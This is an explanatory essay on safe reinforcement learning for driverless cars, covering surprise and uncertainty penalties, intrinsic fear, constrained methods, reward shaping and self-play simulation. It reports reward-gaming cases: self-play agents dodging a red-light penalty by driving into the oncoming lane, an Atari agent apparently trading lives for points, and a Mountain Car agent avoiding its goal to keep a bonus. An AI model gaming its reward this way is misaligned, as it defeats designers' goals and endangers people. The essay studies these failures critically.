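Empowerment can detect even a predictable danger if the agent looks more than one step ahead. With three possible actions at each of two steps, a robot on open ground can reach up to nine different results, for an empowerment of 2.2 nats. If the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and one of its first three actions will predictably take it over, nothing it does after falling makes any difference. From the edge it can therefore reach at most seven results, for an empowerment of 1.9 nats.

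Researchers had generally thought that empowerment draws agents to places where they have great influence, such as the middle of a room or a junction of corridors. That does not explain why it can also drive them into a corner to escape a predator. Lidayan and colleagues put information capture in the same class as empowerment because it too combines a bonus for exploration with a penalty. They also note that most tests of empowerment have used small, finite environments. Empowerment is difficult to calculate when states or actions are numerous or continuous, as they are for a car. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) offer an efficient algorithm and test it on several standard control problems, which are still much simpler than traffic.

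A more basic limit is that empowerment measures the agent's own options. A car that forces a cyclist off the road can still turn left, turn right or go straight on. If a surgical robot cuts an artery, the patient may die while the robot's instruments move as freely as before. Empowerment would protect the patient only if the engineer measured the robot's influence on something the injury takes away, such as the range of healthy states the robot could still bring the patient to.

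## What it costs to learn avoidance from accidents

Even without a surprise penalty, an agent that overvalues a dangerous place can correct the mistake if it has enough accidents there. Lidayan and colleagues' second condition, that the agent does not already expect danger, matters because they consider those accidents too damaging in the real world. The total damage depends on how often the danger does harm and how much the agent learns each time, and engineers can reduce it in several ways.

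### Waiting for the first crash

After each trip, an ordinary learner moves its estimate of an action's value by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

In the two-route example, every safe trip past the erratic traffic gives the reward of 10 that the car already expects, so the estimate stays at 10 until the car crashes. With a crash risk of 1 in 100 per trip, the first crash comes on trip 100 on average. There is an even chance of a crash by trip 69, since 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ is 50%. The average is later because some cars go much longer without crashing, and about 8% of all cars have still not crashed after 250 trips.

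Real roads are much safer than this. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as much as one crash per 24,800 km in places that are harder to drive in, such as San Francisco. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The table applies these rates to a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 mph, or 60,000 miles a day.

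| Event, at human rates | Average distance between events | Average wait for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in San Francisco | 15,400 miles | 6 hours |
| Police-reported crash, US | 497,000 miles | 8 days |
| Death, US | 91 million miles | 4 years |

An untrained car would crash far more often than a human driver, so it would learn quickly at first. But as it improved, it would have fewer accidents and so fewer chances to learn from them.

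Checking that the cars have learnt to avoid fatal accidents takes longer still. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. If the true rate is R deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Rn), which falls to 5% when n is 3.0/R. A fleet that has driven that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below R. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's result for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as 275 million miles. The fleet of 100 cars would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

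The required distance grows as human drivers become safer. *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (Fox 32 Chicago, 2026) reported a national rate of 1.02 for those six months, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They also assume that the death rate stays the same throughout the test, but a car that is still learning keeps changing.

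### Why one crash may not be enough

Suppose the car values the erratic route at the average reward of all its trips there. If the first crash comes on trip n, the average falls to 10 − 500/n, which is below the calm route's 8 only if n is less than 250. The 8% of cars that go 250 trips without a crash would keep using the erratic route even after their first one.

Neural networks adjust their estimates in steps rather than keeping exact averages, and the car's response to a crash depends heavily on the step size. With a learning rate of 0.001, a crash lowers the estimate from 10 to 9.5, so the car keeps taking the erratic route. On average, it needs about 500 trips and five crashes before the estimate drops below 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single crash lowers the estimate to −40, and the car switches routes at once. But if it tries the erratic route again from time to time, as exploring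 agents do, there is a 73% chance that the next 31 trips on it will all be safe, which is enough to bring the estimate back above 8.

The punishment also arrives at the moment of impact, after the mistake, which was choosing to follow the van closely. In the simplest algorithms, each update carries the effect of the crash back by only one step. At ten steps a second, a car that needs three seconds' warning has to carry it back 30 steps. The car can do this by training repeatedly on a stored record of one crash, as long as it keeps that record.

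### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) shows that a neural network can learn to avoid a catastrophe and later forget to do so. The paper studies DQN, an algorithm that trains on a store of past experience. Once the agent avoids accidents, the store fills with safe behaviour. If a car's store holds a million steps, at ten steps a second, a crash drops out of it after about 28 hours of driving. A larger store only delays the problem, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the training data. The network's estimates of the value of dangerous states can then drift upwards until the agent tries them again. Lipton and colleagues imagine a driverless car that has to hit pedestrians every so often to remember not to. A larger penalty for each catastrophe does not solve this, since the agent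 forgets the penalty along with the catastrophe.

The researchers built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the effect. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN agent soon learns to turn back in time, but with further training it comes to move right wherever it is and starts falling again. The researchers compare this with a robot barber that earns more praise the closer it shaves, until the blade cuts the customer. DQN also never stopped failing in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

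Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network F, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. The agent then trains on the reward

r′ = r − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it in a list of dangerous states and the earlier states of that episode in a list of safe ones. The fear model draws half of its training examples from each list. Danger therefore stays at half of its training data, however rare accidents become.

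In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents in Cart-Pole needed a longer warning. When Lipton and colleagues tried a short one, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, too late for the agent to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from severe. The researchers settled on k = 20. For a car that takes ten steps a second, k = 5 would give half a second's warning and k = 20 would give two seconds.

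Simply training DQN more often on its past catastrophes, without a fear model, brought no improvement.

On three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with a fear model earned higher scores than plain DQN. In Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. In Freeway, plain DQN scored no points in the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross the road. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the number of lost lives about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to trade lives for points, which would be worrying in a driverless car.

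They also prove that the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous state at most a fraction ε of the time. With λ = 40, this guarantee is useless once ε reaches 2.5%, because the bound then equals the highest possible reward. A car in dense traffic might well spend more than 2.5% of its time within two seconds of a possible collision.

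Despite its name, intrinsic fear needs someone outside the system to define what counts as a catastrophe. It also needs a catastrophe to happen before the fear model has any dangerous states to learn from. In the two-route example, it would do nothing until the first crash, on trip 100 on average. After that, the car would not have to crash again to keep avoiding the danger, and a whole fleet could share a fear model trained on one car's accident.

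### What a surprise penalty needs instead

The model behind a surprise penalty learns from every observation, so it can learn without a crash. It needs enough data from ordinary driving to predict normal traffic, and recordings of human drivers could supply that data before the car first moves.

Evidence of erratic driving also accumulates much faster than evidence of a crash risk. In the earlier example, the gap to a steady vehicle has a standard deviation of 2 m and the gap to the van has one of 6 m. A single measurement behind the van favours "erratic" over "steady" by 2.9 nats on average, or a factor of about 18, so two or three independent measurements would usually settle the question. Measurements a tenth of a second apart are not independent, so in practice this might take several seconds. A safe trip carries almost no information about the crash risk. A hundred safe trips in a row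 favour "no risk" over "a risk of 1 in 100" by a factor of only 2.7.

A surprise penalty can therefore apply before the first accident, which intrinsic fear cannot do. But the engineer still has to know that unpredictable vehicles cause crashes. SMiRL's tests also did not isolate the benefit of this early penalty, because its agents fell while learning.

### Colliding slowly

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, accept that a robot has to collide in order to learn, and try to keep its collisions slow. Their robot uses neural networks to estimate the probability of a collision from a camera image and a planned sequence of moves. To measure model uncertainty, the researchers train an ensemble of these networks on different random samples of the robot's experience, and randomly switch off some units in each one. The robot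 then calculates a pessimistic probability

P = L(m + cσ)

where m is the average of the networks' raw outputs, σ is their standard deviation, c sets the degree of pessimism, and L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns a raw output into a probability. The cost of a collision grows with the square of the speed v, so the robot weighs its progress against an expected collision cost proportional to Pv².

For example, an average output of −3 gives a collision probability of 5%. If the networks' outputs have a standard deviation of 2, and c is also 2, the pessimistic probability is 73%. A robot that flies at 1.6 m/s in the familiar scene would have to slow to about 0.4 m/s in the unfamiliar one to keep the same expected collision cost. As it gains experience and the networks' outputs converge, it can speed up.

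Kahn and colleagues first tried this on a simulated drone that had to fly past a cylinder. Without the uncertainty term, the drone reached a speed close to its target of 0.5 m/s, but collided at faster speeds during training. With the term, it collided at slower speeds, although too much pessimism also slowed its progress on the task.

To check whether the term worked simply by making the drone more cautious everywhere, the researchers replaced the uncertainty with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and lowered its performance, while a constant of 100 made it much safer but left it performing badly. Penalizing collisions more heavily did not make training safer either. This control is useful evidence for uncertainty penalties in general because it shows that the benefit depended on where the drone was cautious.

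They then tested a real drone, five times with the uncertainty term and five times without. With the term, the drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s and ended below it. The results for a one-tenth-scale car were weaker. The car learned from about 15 minutes of driving and was free to hit obstacles at full speed. With the uncertainty term, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and drove about as well. However, each version was trained only twice, and both versions still collided in about 30% of attempts at the end.

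The method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If they are too low, the robot may crash at speed, and if they are too high, it never speeds up. Unlike a surprise penalty, the method uses networks that predict collisions, and these networks cannot learn without collisions. The method also assumes that slow collisions are harmless. That is true of a toy car hitting a wall, but not of a full-sized car hitting a cyclist, and a surgical instrument can do serious damage at very low speed.

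### Human intervention

In the tests with the real drone, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each intervention as a collision, so the drone could learn from it without crashing. Training also started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in a crash, so the drone had examples of what to avoid before it first flew by itself.

A safety driver could do the same for a car. Suppose the driver prevents 19 out of 20 crashes in the two-route example. The car would still get a lesson every 100 trips on average, but would crash only once every 2,000. To give the car its first lesson sooner, the driver would have to intervene earlier, for instance whenever the gap to the van becomes uncomfortably small. If that happens ten times as often as an imminent crash, the first lesson comes after about ten trips. The car would then learn the driver's idea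 of danger, including any mistakes in it, and the driver would have to stay alert through long uneventful periods.

### Learning from recorded driving

A car can also learn from records of other people's driving, without taking any risks itself. But these records contain few accidents, since the US has only about two police-reported crashes per million miles driven. The car therefore has to estimate what would happen in manoeuvres that careful drivers avoid. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will tend to pick one whose reward it has overestimated.

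MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), a method from 2020, counters this by penalizing uncertainty. It trains several models of the environment on the records, each forecasting the next state and reward as a bell curve. The agent then practises inside these models and loses reward in proportion to the width of the widest forecast.

For example, suppose the models predict a reward of 12, with an uncertainty of 3, for a tight overtaking manoeuvre that no recorded driver tried, and a reward of 8, with an uncertainty of 0.5, for staying behind. A penalty of 2 per unit of uncertainty lowers these values to 6 and 7, so the car stays behind. In theory, if the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the models' errors, the agent never overestimates the reward a policy would earn.

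A penalty on unfamiliar situations suits an agent that learns only from records better than it suits an exploring car. The car that avoided the new bypass missed the chance to learn that it was safe, but an agent limited to records could not have tried the bypass during training anyway. Its training causes no accidents, although it will keep avoiding safe manoeuvres until someone adds them to the records. MOPO's penalty applies to the amber light as well as the unfamiliar tram, because inherent randomness can also widen a forecast.

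### Crashing in a simulator

A simulator lets an agent have as many accidents as it needs to learn to avoid them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, trained a driving program on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. The program learned by self-play, with copies of itself controlling the other vehicles, and never saw human driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, can produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

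Human drivers covering the same distance on US roads would have about 2,000 police-reported crashes and cause about 11 deaths. A self-play agent would do far worse while learning, because it begins by acting at random and crashes frequently. After training, the Apple program averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. That is more than 3 million km, or about four times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers. The comparison favors the program, though, because the traffic around it consisted of its own copies.

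*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, in which a car learns from simulated accidents. The agent earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. For hitting another vehicle it loses C(1 + 0.1v), where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs from driver to driver. At 50 km/h and C = 1, a collision cancels out almost ten waypoints. Because C varies, some simulated drivers try hard to avoid collisions while others largely ignore them. The agent therefore shares the road with erratic vehicles and can learn from crashing into them, without needing a surprise penalty.

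Their programs trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor and collected 57 or 630 years of driving experience, depending on the network type. On a standard set of test routes, they scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Apple's program. Their main faults were leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules. On collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, the better of the two did about as well as Apple's.

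The failures show that a simulated car learns only what its simulator contains. In early experiments, the agents took bends at speeds impossible on a real road, until Sisask and colleagues added a limit on tyre grip. They also had to vary how the steering and accelerator responded during training, because otherwise the agents made no meaningful progress in a more realistic simulator. Some agents avoided the penalty for crossing the line at a red light by driving around the line in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected.

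A real car also has to work from camera images, whereas these simulators supply the exact position of every vehicle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a teacher program on exact positions, then trains a second program to imitate it from simulated images. Its results suggest that the skill carries over to real images after some adaptation, although doing well on recorded images is not the same as driving on a road.

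People are the hardest part of traffic to simulate. *SPACeR* (2025) lists behaviour that differs from human driving as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a program that maximizes its reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. Other drivers could then need to avoid a car trained by self-play.

Simulation also weakens the second condition of Lidayan and colleagues' argument. A car that has crashed into thousands of erratic vehicles in a simulator already predicts danger near them, so a surprise penalty would count that danger twice. The condition still holds for hazards missing from the simulator, such as a type of human driver that never appeared in self-play. For those hazards, penalizing model uncertainty would be more useful than penalizing all surprise, because the penalty would apply mainly in situations the simulator didn't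 cover.

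## How large the penalty should be, and whether it distorts the final policy

The weight of a surprise penalty, η, is the amount of reward the agent loses per nat of surprise. In the two-route example, each trip produces 3.0 nats of surprise on the route past erratic traffic and 0.5 on the calm route. A car that has never crashed still takes the dangerous route if η is below 0.8, and it stays parked if η is above 16. Between those values, it correctly takes the calm route.

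That range is wide, but it scales with the task reward. If an engineer multiplied every reward by ten, the range would run from 8 to 160. It also depends on when the reward arrives. In the earlier variant with a 100-step trip and a reward only on arrival, the range runs from about 0.025 to 0.5, so a penalty of 1 per nat would keep the car parked.

In their experiments, Lidayan and colleagues scale each pseudo-reward to the same order of magnitude as the task reward. This is a sensible start, but it would not have revealed the problem with the late reward, because the totals per trip are the same in both cases.

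### A price that follows a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the choice of a weight with the choice of a limit. The agent maximises its return on condition that its expected total cost stays within a budget d. The most common way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which maximises

return − λ(cost − d)

and raises the price λ while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual design, in which one network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. RPC sets its price for information in the same way.

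Suppose the car has a budget of 1 nat of surprise per trip, and after each trip the penalty weight changes by a tenth of the excess over budget. The weight starts at zero and rises by 0.2 per trip on the erratic route. Once it passes 0.8, the car switches to the calm route, where surprise is 0.5 nats under budget, so the weight falls by 0.05 per trip until the car switches back. In the long run, the car takes the erratic route on one trip in five, and its average surprise equals the 1-nat budget. To keep the car off the erratic route entirely, the engineer would need a budget of 0.5 nats or less.

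A budget has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the task reward. If all rewards were ten times larger, λ would climb to about 8. But the engineer now has to know how much surprise a safe trip involves, and harmless adverts use up the budget as fast as erratic vans do. The starting value of λ also matters, because a value near zero offers little protection against a first accident. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an agent may break its limits during learning if λ is too small, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too large.

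The car's switching back and forth is a mild form of a known problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the best λ jumps from zero when the policy is under budget to as large as possible when it is over, even if the agent knows its costs exactly. The paper proposes a rule with a single best λ that changes continuously.

Another option is to penalize only the excess over the budget. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark, includes one such algorithm, P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent is over budget and lowers it otherwise. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally enforces a limit exactly only if its weight is infinite. With a budget of 0.5 nats and a squared penalty, the car would still take the erratic route on 16% of its trips at a weight of 1, and on 1.6% at a weight of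 10. A penalty proportional to the excess would stop these trips entirely once its weight passed 0.8.

A limit on total surprise over the whole trip also lets the car incur more surprise beside the van if it incurs less on quiet roads. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit for every state instead. Each state then needs its own λ, which a neural network has to supply, and the standard update makes such a network oscillate severely. Their method stabilizes the network, partly by adding a squared penalty.

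### Potential-based shaping

The agent receives the penalty on every visit, whether an engineer sets its size directly or through a budget. The taxi that avoids Times Square because of the adverts there will therefore keep avoiding it, since the detour is the best policy for the penalized reward.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who is also an author of *BAMDP Shaping*, found a form of pseudo-reward that avoids this distortion. The engineer gives each state s a score φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in score whenever it moves from s to s′:

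F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

To discourage the taxi from entering Times Square, the engineer could give the square a score of −3 and every other place a score of zero. With γ = 0.95, a taxi that spends three steps in the square then receives these pseudo-rewards:

| Move | Pseudo-reward | Discount | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the square | −2.85 | 1.00 | −2.85 |
| Stay | +0.15 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
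| Stay | +0.15 | 0.90 | +0.14 |
| Leave | +3.00 | 0.86 | +2.57 |

The discounted contributions add up to zero. The taxi receives a penalty on entering the square and, by the time it has left, rewards that exceed the penalty by just enough to offset the discounting. An ordinary penalty of 1 for each step in the square would lower the same trip's discounted return by 2.85.

The same cancellation happens for any scores and any route. Written out, the pseudo-rewards are

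[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Every score after the first appears twice, with opposite signs, so the sum is −φ(s₀) as long as the scores are bounded. No policy can change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any pseudo-reward of another form that depends only on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in at least some environments.

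Without an extra rule, a taxi whose trip ended in the square would never get its 3 back. The usual solution is to set the score to zero at the last step, which gives back any points still deducted. A car that crashes in erratic traffic also gets its 3 back, but this is trivial compared with a loss of 490.

### What repayment costs in protection

If the penalty cancels out, it can help only while the agent's estimates are still wrong. The shaped value of an action equals its true value minus φ(s), so starting all shaped estimates at zero amounts to starting the true-value estimates at φ(s). A potential of −3 therefore acts as a pessimistic first guess, which the agent can correct with experience.

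Trips without a crash also overwrite the first estimates that the potential gives the car. Suppose these are 7 for the erratic route and 7.5 for the calm one, and the car corrects an estimate by a tenth of the error after each trip. At first it prefers the calm route. But each safe trip on the erratic route earns 10, and four of them raise that route's estimate above 8. The chance that all four are safe is 96%. The car then prefers the dangerous route until it crashes, whereas an ordinary penalty would have held the estimate at 7. Shaping avoids distorting the final policy, but in this example it loses most of the protection against the first accident.

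Repayment can also spoil the guidance. Lidayan and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to leave a valley. It loses 1 per step, for up to 200 steps, until it reaches a flag on one slope, and it has to build up speed by first climbing the other. They compared three pseudo-rewards, with ten training runs each:

- A bonus for distance from the valley floor helped the car climb early in training, but it eventually learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the bonus.
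- Ordinary shaping with the same distance as the score left the best policy unchanged but did not help the car learn, possibly because the car soon lost its gains when it rolled back.
- Shaping with the greatest distance reached so far in training helped the car reach the flag sooner and left the best policy unchanged.

Whether the plain bonus distorted the final policy depended on its weight, while the third version was safe at any weight.

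### Scores over the whole learning history

The greatest distance so far depends on the car's history, so it does not fit the 1999 form. Lidayan and colleagues extend shaping to scores φ(h) that depend on everything the agent has experienced. The pseudo-reward for each step from history h to h′ is γφ(h′) − φ(h). They prove two theorems about this extended form of shaping.

The first result concerns whole learning algorithms, which they treat as policies for the larger process that includes the agent's knowledge. A pseudo-reward is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form. The proof again relies on the scores cancelling, this time over the agent's whole lifetime.

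They illustrated the theorem by training a program to play two slot machines, with ten pulls per game. The machines had payout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in random order. The pseudo-reward counted pulls of whichever machine had paid out first. When it was used directly as a bonus, the program stuck with its first winner even when that was the bad machine. Using it as a score sped up training, and the program still converged on the best strategy.

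Minus the current surprise is a valid score under this theorem. But a car normally learns its driving policy over many separate trips, and the theorem does not rule out distortion of a policy learned that way.

The second theorem covers this case. Over a trip of N steps, all the scores cancel except the first and the last, which leaves γᴺφ(h_end) − φ(h_start). Every policy shares the starting history, but the final score depends on how the car drives. If φ is bounded and never falls during training, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the real one. The proof assumes that all trips have the same length, so a trip that ends early must receive its remaining pseudo-rewards at once.

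Surprise does not meet the condition, because it rises when the van swerves and falls when the road clears. Suppose trips last 100 steps, γ is 0.99, and the score is minus the current surprise, which is 3.0 nats in Times Square and 0.5 a street away. Stopping on the quiet street is then worth 0.92 more than stopping in the square (0.99¹⁰⁰ × 2.5). This advantage never shrinks, so a taxi that loses less than 0.92 by dropping its passenger a street short will keep doing so.

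Using the highest surprise so far does not solve the problem, because its negative can only fall, while the theorem needs a score that can only rise. Any untried route that might set a new record would look worse by the size of the drop, so the car avoids the route and never takes the drop, even though it would happen only once for that record.

Lidayan and colleagues fix the curiosity bonus by splitting it in two. The first part is ordinary shaping, with the prediction error of a frozen model as the score for each state. The second rewards the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which never falls. An engineer could turn the first part into a penalty by reversing its sign, and could update the frozen model between trips. The second part rewards learning and has no counterpart in a penalty. The penalty would therefore be ordinary shaping alone, and its effect can wear off before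 the first crash.

### When a lasting penalty is justified

All of these results treat the task reward as the true goal, but an engineer may have left a real harm out of it. Suppose the busy route earns 10 per trip and the calm one 8, but driving the busy route often forces cyclists to brake hard, a harm worth 4 per trip that the reward ignores. The busy route is then really worth 6, less than the calm one. With potential-based shaping, the car would still end up on the busy route. A lasting penalty of 1 per nat lowers the reward to 7 for the busy route and 7.5 for the calm one, so the car takes the calm one.

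The same penalty makes each trip worse by 2 if there is no hidden harm and better by 2 if there is, so in this case the engineer should keep it only if a hidden harm is more likely than not. A lasting penalty of this kind is a crude correction to the task reward. If the car's sensors can detect cyclists braking, it is better to penalize that directly. The argument for a lasting surprise penalty is strongest where nobody can measure the harm in time, as with nerve damage that a patient notices weeks after an operation.

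Where the reward is complete, the penalty should eventually fade, but lowering it as evidence about accidents comes in would be safer than following a fixed timetable. On a timetable, a car in the two-route example that had not yet crashed would return to the erratic route as soon as η fell below 0.8. That route is better only if its crash risk is below 0.4% per trip, since 10 − 500 × 0.004 = 8, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 750 trips without a crash. The penalized car does not make those trips, so the evidence would have to come from a simulator or other drivers.

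### A sufficient penalty for labelled unsafe states

An engineer who can say which states are unsafe can calculate how large the penalty needs to be. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, treat an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent loses C at every step forever. They also allow for states that are not yet unsafe but inevitably lead to one that is, such as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. They assume that the agent reaches an unsafe state at most H steps after entering one of these states.

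An agent that makes a fatal move can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before it starts losing C. An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. The safe choice is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99 and H = 10 as in the experiments, the penalty C must exceed 0.106 per step. For an agent that never leaves the trap, the discounted penalties add up to 10.6, about as much as it could earn in eleven steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second and needs three seconds to stop has H = 30, which raises the total to 35. If its discount factor is only 0.95, the total is 73, because a lower discount factor gives less weight to a crash three seconds away.

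The formula assumes that each action has only one possible result. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes but leave the experiments to later work. When the agent has to learn how its world behaves, their proof requires a model that lists every possible next state, and the agent plans for the worst one. An erratic van would make that list long, so the car would have a reason to keep its distance even without a penalty on surprise.

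The algorithm trains an ensemble of models, and the agent practises on short sequences they generate. Crashes in these imagined sequences carry the penalty, so in principle the agent can learn to avoid a state labelled unsafe before ever visiting it. In practice, the algorithm averages over the models because planning for the worst case made the agent explore too little, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

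Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. A violation was usually a fall. The method achieved similar or higher returns than four other safe learning methods, including Lagrangian ones, with a fraction of the violations. When they set the penalty C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed learning.

### The smallest penalty that always works

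Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as possible whatever its task. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. On entering an unsafe state, the agent should receive a reward just below

(R_min − R_max) × D/K

or just below R_min, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. K, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of finishing safely. The penalty therefore grows if the agent could otherwise gain by cutting a long task short, or if its choices have only a small effect on the risk.

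In the paper's simplest example, the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step. The goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the agent goes there because that ends the task with a smaller total penalty. It heads for the goal only if the penalty for the unsafe state is greater than 2, which is the threshold the formula gives for D = 2 and K = 1.

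In the two-route example, the ordinary rewards are 8 and 10, a trip counts as one step, and the choice of route changes the chance of a safe trip by 0.01. The formula gives (8 − 10) × 1/0.01 = −200. The exact threshold is −190, so the formula is slightly stricter than necessary. The paper's claim that any milder penalty makes the agent unsafe is too strong, since an agent needs no penalty if the safe route already has the highest reward. The crash penalty in the example is 490, which is already large enough. The car takes the wrong route because it has not yet experienced that penalty, so a formula for the penalty's size cannot fix the problem.

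Because D and K are hard to measure, the practical version of ROSARL sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, and assumes that K is 1. The lowest value starts at zero, so in the example of the two routes the penalty would be only 10 before the first crash. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the estimate to grow each time the agent enters an unsafe state, so when outcomes are random, the method relies on accidents to raise the penalty.

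The ROSARL paper compares its method with two constrained methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with every collision set to end the episode. The two methods are TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimization), which is designed to keep every policy update within the budget. Over ten training runs, both had a fairly high failure rate even with a budget of zero. ROSARL's failure rate was much lower, but so was its return. ROSARL also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, whether the agent breaks a vase or hits a child.

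### An evolved cost

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) also found that constrained methods with a budget of zero still broke their limits after training. Setting the budget below zero eventually stopped CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and it made little difference to a Lagrangian method. They suspected that the penalty came too late, because the agent received it only after entering a hazard.

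They therefore added a second cost, which a tiny neural network with 41 parameters computes from the agent's hazard sensors. They used artificial evolution to find this network, starting with 50 random networks and training two agents with each. They then kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest violations, made altered copies of those, and repeated the process. The winning network penalizes the agent for coming close to a hazard, which adds a safety margin.

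With this cost, both algorithms reached zero violations by the end of training, even on tasks and obstacles not used in the search, though they earned less reward. On a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian agent reached zero violations, while CPO failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost. A margin set by hand at three times the hazard's size also stopped all violations but lowered the reward much more.

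The evolved cost resembles the warning before harm that a surprise penalty is meant to provide. But He and colleagues found it by letting a hundred agents per generation run into hazards, which is feasible only in simulation. When they removed the original cost for actual violations and kept only the evolved one, violations did not fall to zero.

### Labels and the missing comparison

Each of these methods needs someone to define harm. The method of Thomas and colleagues needs a function that classifies any state, including an imagined one, as safe or unsafe. ROSARL needs a signal when the agent enters an unsafe state. AutoCost needs a signal for each violation and sensors that already identify hazards. A surprise penalty needs no such labels; the designer only has to judge that unpredictability is a bad sign in the domain.

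This advantage is smaller for cars than for surgical robots. A collision is easy to define, and the hard part is predicting which situations lead to one. Surgical damage is harder to label because it may be invisible to the robot's camera.

Research on constrained learning has moved towards relying more on constraints. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines robot tasks using only constraints, so training sets the weights and engineers don't have to tune them. Zhang and colleagues report better safety and higher returns than the leading safe learning methods, but the methods they compared against, like those ROSARL was compared against, rely on a defined cost. No study seems to have directly compared a constrained learning method with negative surprise or information cost while counting accidents from the first day of training.

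## Evidence from driverless cars

The case for a surprise penalty in driving depends on whether surprising traffic is more dangerous than predictable traffic and whether a car that avoids surprise has fewer accidents. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. Studies of surprise measure how other road users behave and do not train a car. Studies that do train cars mainly use uncertainty to overrule the trained policy, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward during training.

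### Computing surprise from a motion forecast

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström computed surprise from sensor recordings made by the driverless cars of their employer, Waymo. They used a neural network trained on real traffic to forecast each vehicle's position. The network uses the lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and past movements to predict several possible paths, each with a probability. For each path, it produces a bell curve for the vehicle's position at every future moment, with wider curves for later moments. The forecast for any one moment is the sum of that moment's curves, weighted by the probabilities of their paths.

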